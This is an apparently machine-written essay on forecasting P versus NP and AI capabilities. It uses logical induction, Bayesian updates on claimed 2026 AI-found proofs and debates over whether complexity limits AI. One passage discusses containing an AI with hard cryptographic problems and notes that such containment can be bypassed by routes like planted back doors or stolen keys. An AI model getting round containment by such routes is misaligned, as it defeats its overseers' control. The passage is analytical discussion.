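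The rules describe a reasoner who instantly sees every consequence of what they know, which no person or computer can do. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, asks for a theory of what observers with limited computing power can infer about the world. The planted clique of his title is a group of points that someone has secretly linked to one another in a random network. Suppose the network has a million points, each pair has an even chance of a link, and the hidden group has 50 points. A fully linked group that large would almost never arise by chance, so a full list of the links determines which points are in it. But no known algorithm could find it in a reasonable time. Someone who has the list but can't find the group can still sensibly give any particular point a 1 in 20,000 chance of belonging to it. Uncertainty about something that already follows from what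 we know is called logical uncertainty.

A polemical blog post, *Edward Witten, dinner table group think, and P=NP* (2018), argues that such probabilities make no sense in this part of mathematics, because anyone can reach any figure by picking convenient arguments. Ewin Tang had just found a fast algorithm for ordinary computers to recommend films, a task on which Aaronson had expected only a quantum computer to be fast. The post treats this as a hint that P equals NP. The strength of that hint depends on how much more likely the discovery would be if P equalled NP than if it didn't. Tang's algorithm exploits a special simplicity in tables of people's tastes, which could exist in either case, so the discovery should hardly change anyone's estimate.

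The post favoured even odds, but the probabilities this gives depend on how we list the options. P = NP and NP = EXP can't both be true, because P differs from EXP. Giving each a 50% chance would leave no probability for the majority view, that all three classes differ. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, thought agnosticism about P versus NP could be too sceptical.

### Logical induction

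*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the demand for perfect insight with one a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 97 cents for P ≠ NP means a probability of 97%. Every day a program announces its prices and must buy or sell at them, while a separate prover slowly adds to a list of theorems. The program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount.

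Suppose the program always priced shares in "digit n of π is a 7" at 20 cents when n is so large that nobody has computed the digit. If the digits are as evenly spread as they seem, a trader who sold one share in each of these sentences would lose 80 cents about one time in ten and gain 20 cents otherwise, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. To stop these profits from growing forever, the program has to move its prices towards 10 cents. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a logical inductor also learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the individual sentences.

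Some mathematical sentences are never proved or refuted. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape and still stop. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports an AI-assisted proof that the usual axioms of mathematics can't determine BB(230). If shares in a sentence paid out only once it was proved, their prices would measure what is provable instead of what is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. It values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that doesn't contradict the theorems proved so far. One share in a sentence and one in its negation are together worth $1 under all such assignments, so the two probabilities add up to 1 even if neither sentence has a proof.

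Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm deals with unknown unknowns by working through every possible trading program, including strategies nobody has formulated, which makes it far too slow to use. Its guarantee also concerns the long run, so it can't show whether 97 cents is the right price for P ≠ NP today. People so far need cruder ways to allow for ideas they haven't had.

### A catch-all hypothesis

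The simplest way to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of is to add "something else" to the list of explanations and give it a share of the probability. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. The earlier example of 20 research groups included a 30% chance that a fast algorithm, if it exists, depends on an idea none of the groups could have had. After all the groups failed, the probability that a fast algorithm exists was still 24%, and nearly all of that came from the catch-all, because it predicts failure just as well as P ≠ NP does. Someone still has to guess how large the catch-all's share should be, though this method makes the guess explicit.

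In Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow explains that such an algorithm might do no searching and ignore what the problem means. Gasarch gave him an example that uses a network's eigenvalues, which are numbers a computer can quickly calculate from the links. For all anyone knows, some odd relation between two eigenvalues in prime-numbered positions holds exactly when the network has a large clique. Nobody has a reason to believe this, but nobody can rule out all such relations either.

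### Counting ideas that have appeared once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only one caught of their species, the next butterfly has about a 12% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. The reasoning is that when the 100 butterflies are shuffled, the last one belongs to a species missing from the other 99 only if it is one of those 12.

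The previous section listed seven results that overturned a pessimistic belief about computation, if we include the claimed Fourier transform. If each rests on its own idea, then all seven kinds of idea have appeared only once, and the estimated chance that the next such surprise will use a new kind is seven out of seven, or 100%. But we could also say that five of them use algebra, one uses geometry and one uses counting. Only two kinds have then appeared once, so the estimate is two out of seven, or 29%. Biologists mostly agree on what a species is, but there is no standard way to sort ideas, so the estimate depends on how we choose to sort them.

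Even with such a standard, the formula would estimate only the chance that the next surprise uses a new idea, not the chance that it concerns 3-SAT. It also assumes that future discoveries come from the same source as past ones, but AI systems may find different ideas than people do.

### When a new possibility appears

In a 2013 paper, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered. Under this rule, called reverse Bayesianism, people make room for the new possibility by reducing the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion.

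Suppose that in 1975 someone gave a 10% chance that an ordinary computer could factor large numbers quickly and a 90% chance that no computer could. Later they hear of quantum computers and give a 30% chance that only a quantum computer can. Under the rule, the old possibilities fall to 7% and 63%, which keeps their ratio at one to nine. But perhaps by "no computer" the person meant no *ordinary* computer, so the quantum possibility was part of the 90% all along. In this case, Karni and Vierø's approach is to split the 90% into 60% and 30% and leave the 10% unchanged.

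P versus NP is always like the second case, because it has only two possible answers. Imagining a new type of algorithm only divides "P equals NP" into smaller possibilities, so someone who gave it 3% should stay at 3% until they have evidence that the new type works. This rule is useful because a vivid idea can seem more probable than it is. But it can't correct a 3% that was wrong from the start, and the 30% in the factoring example was again a guess.

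### Allowing for a mistaken argument

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed physicists' arguments that a new particle collider had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. They pointed out that a probability of one in a billion assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

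Suppose we estimate a risk at one in a billion, but the argument behind the estimate has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw. If it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The same formula applies to confidence about P versus NP. When Williams put the chance that P equals NP at 20%, Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity (2018) that this was "nearly 20% too high". He wrote that the field had seen no surprises of that size since the early 1990s. Later proofs, such as the one for testing primes, were surprising, but they established theorems people already expected to be true. No one had found a method significantly better than brute force for deciding whether an arbitrary circuit can output 1.

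Suppose that Fortnow's reasons, if sound, reduce the chance of P = NP to 0.1%, and that without them we would go back to Williams's 20%. If we are 90% sure that they are sound, the overall chance is 0.09% plus 2%, or about 2.1%. To bring it down to 0.2%, we would have to be 99.5% sure, which is hard when the argument rests on what people have failed to find.

One of Fortnow's reasons looks weaker now, because the claimed refutation of ETH would be a large surprise about a well-known problem. His point about circuits mostly holds. Translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate, so a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,000 variables. Trying all 2<sup>100</sup> inputs would still take fewer steps than running the new algorithms on that formula.

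### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given a reason to make such allowances large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when one nobody had yet conceived would have fitted their evidence just as well. His main examples are nineteenth-century accounts of heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concludes from this record that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has imagined.

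Some philosophers reply that most scientific work is recent, so a search by a few Victorian naturalists is weak evidence about one by thousands of modern specialists. This reply is only partly convincing for complexity theory, where some of the refuted beliefs had survived decades of work by modern specialists. Stanford also argues that large, competitive institutions make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas, which resembles Gasarch's worry about groupthink.

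A better reply is that mathematics has proofs. A theory nobody has thought of could in principle replace any theory in physics, but proofs rule out any algorithm that solves the halting problem, or that plays generalised chess perfectly in polynomial time. Stanford's argument therefore applies only to conjectures. It has real force there, because an undiscovered algorithm could show that P equals NP.

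### Updating on the exponential time hypothesis

We can use the claims about ETH to see how much one surprise should matter. We start with Aaronson's figure from before October, a 3% chance that P equals NP. If P equals NP, 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, so ETH must be false. If P differs from NP, ETH could be true or false, and we'll assume we had thought it 20% likely to be false.

Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, P equals NP in 30, and ETH is false in all 30. P differs from NP in the other 970, and ETH is false in 194 of them. If we learn that ETH is false, 224 cases remain, and P equals NP in 30 of them, or about 13%.

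| Chance that ETH is false if P ≠ NP | Cases left out of 1,000 | New probability of P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 + 194 = 224 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 30 + 485 = 515 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 30 + 776 = 806 | 3.7% |

People who had trusted ETH should therefore change their estimates the most. In 2018, for example, Williams published estimates of 20% for P = NP and 70% for ETH. Since P = NP accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points in which ETH is false, a refutation of ETH should raise his estimate for P = NP to 67%. He may well not accept that figure, because estimates made separately often have consequences people didn't intend, and he could reasonably decide that 70% had been too high for ETH.

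The calculation also ignores how the companies claim to have refuted ETH. They announced algorithms that barely beat exponential time, and P = NP doesn't guarantee that anyone would find those. If such a discovery were one and a half times as likely under P = NP as under P ≠ NP, the 3% would rise only to 4.4%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula can account for uncertainty about the reviewers' verdict. If the refutation has a 90% chance of being right, and we would otherwise go back to 3%, the 13.4% becomes 12.4%.

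Aaronson moved from 3% to 5%. The calculation gives the same change if he thought ETH was about 59% likely to be false even if P differs from NP, but he may not have calculated his round numbers.

### What VP ≠ VNP adds

A month later, the claimed proofs that VP differs from VNP were evidence for the opposite view. The main known link between the two questions is Bürgisser's theorem, which implies that VP differs from VNP if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. That condition is stronger than P ≠ NP. Nobody has shown that VP ≠ VNP implies P ≠ NP.

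For the complex numbers, Bürgisser's theorem assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Alpöge as writing that his method also proves the generalised hypothesis, and that he expects to prove the "extended" one with more time. Mathematicians use these names inconsistently, and many would call the version Bürgisser needs the extended one, so that version may still be unproven.

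We can handle this news the way we handled the news about ETH. When a statement implies a result and we learn that the result is true, we divide the statement's probability by the probability we had given the result. For P = NP, this meant dividing 3% by 22.4%. Suppose we had given 90% to "some problem in NP needs large circuits" and 95% to VP ≠ VNP. Dividing 90% by 95% raises the first probability only modestly, to about 94.7%, because hardly anyone had expected VP to equal VNP.

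Aaronson's move back from 5% to 4% for P = NP is slightly larger than this might suggest. It would make sense if, for example, he had thought VP ≠ VNP was 95% likely if P ≠ NP but only 75% likely if P = NP. The 75% doesn't follow from any theorem, so it has to come from a sense that a world with fast algorithms for NP would probably have other surprising algorithms too.

### What experts said after the results

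The clearest statement in favour of P = NP is attributed to Williams in a summary by Claude, which Twyman, a newsletter writer, published. According to the summary, Williams said that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thinks that P probably differs from NP. These views are compatible, since the probability that P equals NP could rise from 3% to 13% and still be low.

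Aaronson's remarks are about how soon someone might settle whether P = NP. Years earlier, in his responses to Gasarch's poll, he was unsure whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take decades, centuries or millennia, and wondered whether "superintelligent cyborgs" would manage it if humans didn't. After the November results, according to Root.cz, he felt that a proof might not be far off. Another press account, *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, reports only that he thinks a solution may be near, without specifying which answer.

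Others have changed their expectations less. In June Fortnow saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problems AI had solved and the Clay Institute's prize problems. By the end of November, AI systems had produced claimed solutions to two of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. In his later post on the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Fortnow still called P versus NP far out of reach. РБК-Україна reported that Tom Gur of Cambridge University called the progress on VP and VNP "unprecedented", but the researchers it quoted warned against treating the proofs as a solution to P versus NP.

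The Riemann hypothesis shows how different the two kinds of forecast are, because experts were right about the answer but badly wrong about the timing. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so its truth did not surprise them, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out. The date did surprise them, and Zvi quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

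Williams and Aaronson can therefore both be reasonable. Suppose that during 2026 somebody raised their probability for P = NP from 3% to 5%, and their probability that anyone would settle the question within ten years from 2% to 30%. If the timing doesn't depend on the answer, the chance of a proof of P ≠ NP within ten years rises from about 2% to about 28%. That person would have become slightly less confident that P ≠ NP but much more hopeful of seeing it proved.

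The same observation could justify both changes. For decades people had failed to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT or a proof that VP differs from VNP. Many concluded that no such algorithm exists and that a proof was a long way off. If the 2026 claims stand, AI systems found the algorithm and the proof within four weeks, so people's failure to find an algorithm or a proof deserves less weight as evidence than it used to get.

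Failed searches by AI systems now count as evidence too. If laboratories have used them to look for a polynomial-time 3-SAT algorithm and found only slightly subexponential ones, P = NP becomes somewhat less likely. But laboratories don't publish most of their failures, and their models learned mathematics largely from papers people wrote. Although the models have found ideas those people missed, they may have some of the same blind spots.

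## What can a forecaster of machine learning conclude?

Even a forecaster certain that P differs from NP would not know how good AI systems will become. Some writers think hardness results will keep AI within narrow limits, and others think the results hardly matter. Both accept the theorems but disagree about how much real work requires solving computationally hard problems.

### The case that complexity limits AI

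In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against a technological singularity, which he defined as a machine redesigning itself so that its intelligence grows exponentially. In the argument from complexity theory, he wrote that exponential growth in performance is not enough to run algorithms whose required computation grows faster than exponentially, and that no amount of growth will make an undecidable problem decidable. He granted that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI relies largely on heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems well, or even approximately. If P differs from NP, Håstad's seven-eighths limit for 3-SAT is an example of such a limit.

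Walsh expected machines to pass human level within 30 or 40 years. He did not think complexity would prevent this, and doubted only that runaway growth would follow.

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, points out that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Complexity theorists do have an exact definition of hardness, and it covers every possible solver, however clever. Adams argues that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit us, whereas people who worry about superintelligence usually grant it godlike power over information and ask only whether it could act in the physical world. He suggests that anyone who wants to contain an AI should copy cryptographers, who force an attacker to solve a hard problem.

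Adams is right that hardness is the better-defined term. But his examples are NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem, whose typical instances may be easy. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, and nobody has proved that any exist. Even a hard problem can contain an AI only if the AI can't find an easier way around it. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency got around encryption, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post to add bugs, stole private keys and planted back doors in software, none of which requires factoring a large number.

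### What a thousand times more computing buys

Suppose a system can handle a task of size 100 and then gets more computing power. The table shows the size it can handle afterwards, rounded to a whole number.

| Cost of a task of size n | 1,000 times more computing | 1,000,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| n<sup>3</sup> | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.3<sup>n</sup> | 126 | 153 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 110 | 120 |
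| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 101 | 103 |

If the cost of a task of size n grows as 2<sup>n</sup>, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds about 10 to the largest feasible n, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000. If the cost grows as 1.3<sup>n</sup>, the same increase adds about 26. Each further thousandfold increase adds the same amount, so if computing power doubled every two years, a task with cost 2<sup>n</sup> could grow by one unit every two years. Exponential growth in hardware therefore keeps up with exponential costs, though n grows slowly. Walsh's sentence concerns steeper costs such as n!, the number of orders in which someone could do n jobs. Adding the thousandth job multiplies that number by 1,000.

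Even a small addition to n can decide a contest. A traditional chess program searches ahead, and each extra half-move (a move by one player) multiplies its work by about six. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore adds nearly four half-moves. In 1982 Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against one another, and a version that searched one half-move further typically scored about three-quarters of the points or more. If each half-move gives odds of three to one, four give odds of 81 to one, and the program with more computing power should take about 99% of the points.

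The same increase is almost no help against a 128-bit key. An attacker who can test 2<sup>60</sup> keys has one chance in 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> of finding the right one. With a thousand times more computing, the chance is still only one in 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. More computing helps a chess program because it only has to search further than its opponent, whereas the attacker has to find one key among a fixed 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

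### The case that complexity barely limits AI

Gwern restates the argument for limits as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

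If all five premises are true, even the best AI would change little. Gwern accepts that this conclusion follows but considers each premise questionable or false.

The reply to the first premise is that agents can avoid worst cases and accept approximate answers, as AlphaFold does with proteins. They can also take on tasks that people would hardly attempt, such as using a photograph's pixels to work out where it was taken. Gwern answers the third premise by pointing out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Better code, special hardware and more machines might double the manageable problem size or raise it tenfold. The table supports this reply when the number of steps grows as n<sup>3</sup>, but the reply is much weaker for 2<sup>n</sup>.

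Gwern objects to the fourth premise because rewards in a competitive market can be far out of proportion to the advantage. For example, if a shipping company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, better routes that cut its costs by 1.5% would raise its profit by almost half.

Gwern disputes the fifth premise by comparing Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating with that of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Smaller advantages can also build up. A player who wins 55% of games would win about 84% of 101-game matches. But this depends on how rewards are given out. If each game had its own prize, the same player would collect only 55% of the money.

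Gwern adds that an AI could have large effects without being better than people at any single task, because its owner could run millions of copies.

The essay also replies to Ramez Naam, who argued that self-improving AI would level off because each gain in intelligence is harder than the last. Naam published a reader's projections, in which a designer with ability 1 can build an AI with ability 2. If the work needed to build an AI grows with the square of its ability, that AI can use the same computing power to build a successor √2 times as able as itself, or about 2.8. Later generations approach 4 but never reach it. Gwern objects that this keeps computing power fixed. The table shows what happens if computing power doubles with each generation instead, and adds a case in which every extra unit of ability doubles the work.

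| Generation | Cost grows as a square, fixed computing | Cost grows as a square, computing doubles | Cost doubles per unit, computing doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1,024 | 15 |

Nobody knows how to measure ability in such units, so these figures aren't predictions. They show that the rising effort needed for each improvement doesn't by itself determine whether growth stops. In a similar example from Walsh, each improvement is half the size of the last and the total never more than doubles. His conclusion also depends on how quickly the improvements shrink.

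Gwern claims that any one of the objections would destroy the argument for limits. One objection would be enough to show that the argument isn't a proof, but its conclusion could still be true of particular tasks, such as breaking ciphers.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theorists study how the computation needed by a fully general method grows with the size of the problem, but an agent usually faces one particular instance. It may be able to exploit some regularity in that instance, approximate the answer or avoid the problem entirely. A commenter suggested that the rapid growth in the number of combinations might still limit intelligence, because any agent ultimately has to search by trying things. The reply was that engineers design processors without trying every possible design, although someone who didn't know this might have guessed that it was impossible.

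This is a good answer for processors, because engineers build them from parts whose effects they can predict separately. Cryptographers deliberately remove that kind of structure from ciphers, and even the reply's author expected some ciphers to defeat a superintelligence. Randomness is also unlikely to help, since most complexity theorists believe that any problem a fast program can solve with randomness can also be solved quickly without it.

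### Where the two sides differ

The dispute comes down to three properties of a task, and the answers vary from one task to another.

| Task | Does it contain hard instances? | Must the answer be exact? | Do small advantages add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a standard cipher | Probably, by design | Yes | No, a nearly correct key is useless |
| Proving that a chip matches its specification | Sometimes | Yes | Partly, since each proof is useful by itself |
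| Planning deliveries | Seldom in a way that matters | No | Yes, with every trip |
| Playing chess against people | Nobody knows for the 8 × 8 board | No | Yes, with every move |

Walsh and Adams's argument is strong for tasks like codebreaking, and Gwern's is strong for tasks like planning deliveries. Most paid work seems more like planning deliveries, though nobody has surveyed it to find out how often hard instances occur.

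Aaronson gives reasons to expect both easy and hard instances. Instances that arise in practice often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easy. People also abandon many lines of thought, usually without noticing, because they sense the search would be hopeless. But he writes that explicitly asking for the best possible solution "often has a way of finding the hard instances for us". A forecaster should therefore pay attention to words like "optimal", "always" and "guaranteed". For example, complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that an AI will always find the shortest route, but little reason to doubt that it will plan better routes than today's software.

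### People face the same limits

Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go, even though the generalised versions of both games are computationally hard. This counts against Nathan Myhrvold's argument, quoted by Gwern, that people who can work on computationally hard problems will never lack work because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers. Aaronson calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would prevent computers from replacing mathematicians.

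P ≠ NP could protect human workers only if brains did something that computers can't imitate efficiently. Nobody has evidence of this, and people can't solve large 3-SAT formulas by thinking about them. A limit that applies to both people and machines can still leave a huge gap between them. Suppose both try possibilities one at a time on a task that takes 2<sup>n</sup> trials. A person who made one trial a second for 69 years could finish the task for n = 31. A machine that made 10<sup>18</sup> trials a second would reach n = 90 in the same time.

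Aaronson suggests that people succeed at mathematics because evolution and earlier mathematicians gave them useful heuristics, and because they mostly ask questions that belong to some larger theory, which they tend to be able to answer. Machines can use the same heuristics and may find better ones. Years before the recent results, he wrote that once robots overtake us, they will lack a general method for automating mathematical discovery, just as we do. The theorem that van Rooij and colleagues offered as a barrier to human-like AI doesn't change this, because they never showed that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

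### Finding a proof and checking it

A computer can check a formal proof in time that grows modestly with the proof's length. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete in the usual formal systems, so if P differs from NP, no fast program can find every short proof.

*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge's enormous proof of the hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, passed its checks within a day. This shows how quickly a long proof can be checked, but it isn't evidence that finding the proof had to take a lot of computation. In August, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Zvi that finding solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000. A proof that generations of mathematicians failed to find may not be hard for every program to find.

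A quick check also makes an unreliable system more useful. Suppose that each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99.3%, and a checker lets the user find the correct proofs, about five on average, among the failures. Real attempts are not independent, since a system may repeat the same mistake, so the benefit is usually smaller. Even so, a forecaster should expect faster progress on tasks with reliable automatic checks, such as proving theorems or writing programs that have to pass tests, than on tasks such as business strategy, where the results may take years to appear.

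Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians told NPR that they thought it was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. He later said that no one fully understood the Riemann proof either, according to International Business Times.

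In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) trusted the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had already read and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had a readable exposition ready two days after the announcement. Such explanations are more useful to a forecaster than a certificate alone because they help specialists judge which other problems the new idea might solve.

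### AI systems that prove limits on computation

A program can prove limits on programs without paradox, because a proof that a task needs an enormous number of steps can itself be short. For example, the proof that a two-layer circuit needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> AND gates to compute parity fits in a paragraph. A system that proves a limit is still subject to it. If the proofs that VP differs from VNP are correct, computing the permanent with algebraic circuits is as hard for the models that found those proofs as for anyone else.

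The main consequence for a forecaster is that a conjecture's status can now change within weeks. Between 5 October and 30 November 2026, people using AI systems announced results about 3SUM, shortest paths, unique games, ETH, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, VP and VNP, matrix multiplication, the Fourier transform and structured lattices. A forecast written in September that relied on ETH would have needed a new date and probability by the end of October.

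Judgements of what AI can't prove also go out of date. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. In October, according to Aaronson's figures, OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for each one it solved. Anyone who had treated "hundreds" as a stable failure rate would have been badly wrong by then, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI chose the problems and Fortnow was not reporting a count.

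### Gains on paper and measured gains

Better algorithms could in principle make AI systems cheaper to train, which would help those systems find still better algorithms. Matrix multiplication is the obvious candidate because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in large neural networks. But an improved exponent is only a theoretical gain until someone measures a faster program at the sizes people use. If exponents alone determined speed, the record algorithms found by 2024 would multiply matrices with 10,000 rows hundreds of times faster than the standard method, yet nobody uses them.

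OpenAI's exponent of 2.25 is in the same position so far. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* describes the result as primarily theoretical and says it won't suddenly make ChatGPT faster. Root.cz expects important uses for the matrix and Fourier results, but only if programmers can implement them efficiently on real hardware. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any result OpenAI released that month, but he was sure that some of the ideas would have practical value once people understood them.

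Measured gains have mostly come from less famous work. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, as Kasanmascheff explains. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for Google's chips. This made one routine 23% faster, though it didn't lower the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by only 1%, because the routine accounted for about a twentieth of that time. The system also sped up a routine used in running transformers by up to 32.5%.

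Volunteers made a larger measured gain in a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes by mid-2025 by changing the network's design, the rule for adjusting its weights and the precision of its arithmetic. They did not refute a hardness conjecture. Some of their changes may not help with much larger models, so a measurement has to name the model and the hardware.

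### How to write a forecast

A forecaster who relies on a hardness conjecture should state how the forecast could be wrong. The steps below build such a forecast about whether AI will break a widely used type of cryptographic key.

1. **State the capability, the size and the date.** By 31 December 2028, someone will publish the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, found on ordinary computers by a method that an AI system discovered. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

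2. **Check that the task really requires solving the hard problem.** Here the task is factoring itself. A forecast about stealing messages would be different, because a thief might get the key some other way.

3. **Name the conjecture, at the size that matters.** The usual conjecture is that no ordinary computer can factor large random numbers in polynomial time. This forecast depends on a different claim, that no ordinary computer can factor this 2,048-bit number in a practical time. An algorithm with n<sup>10</sup> steps would refute the usual conjecture but still take millions of years. One with n<sup>log log n</sup> steps would not be polynomial, yet for n = 2,048 it would take about 300 billion steps, a few minutes' work for a laptop.

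4. **Give the conjecture's status and the date.** In early December 2026 both claims were unproven. Rumours of a fast factoring method were circulating, but there was no public evidence of one. With the number field sieve, RSA-2048 would take about 90 billion times as much work as the latest public record, so even a thousandfold increase in computing would leave a gap of 90 million.

5. **Estimate the chance that the conjecture fails in a way that matters.** Suppose we give a 10% chance that an AI system finds a far faster method by the end of 2028, a 20% chance that such a method would be practical for RSA-2048 by then, and a 50% chance that someone would publish the factors. Multiplying these gives 1%.

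6. **Leave some probability for a mistake in the reasoning.** Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first five steps contain a serious mistake, and that in this case we would put the chance of success at 10%. The total is 95% of 1% plus 5% of 10%, or about 1.5%.

The percentages are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. Writing them separately shows which ones matter. If the question were whether anyone could factor the number, publicly or in secret, the 50% for publication would no longer apply and the forecast would rise to about 2.4%. If a laboratory demonstrated a polynomial-time method, the 10% would become 100% and the forecast would rise to about 10%. The largest remaining uncertainty would be whether the method was practical at 2,048 bits.
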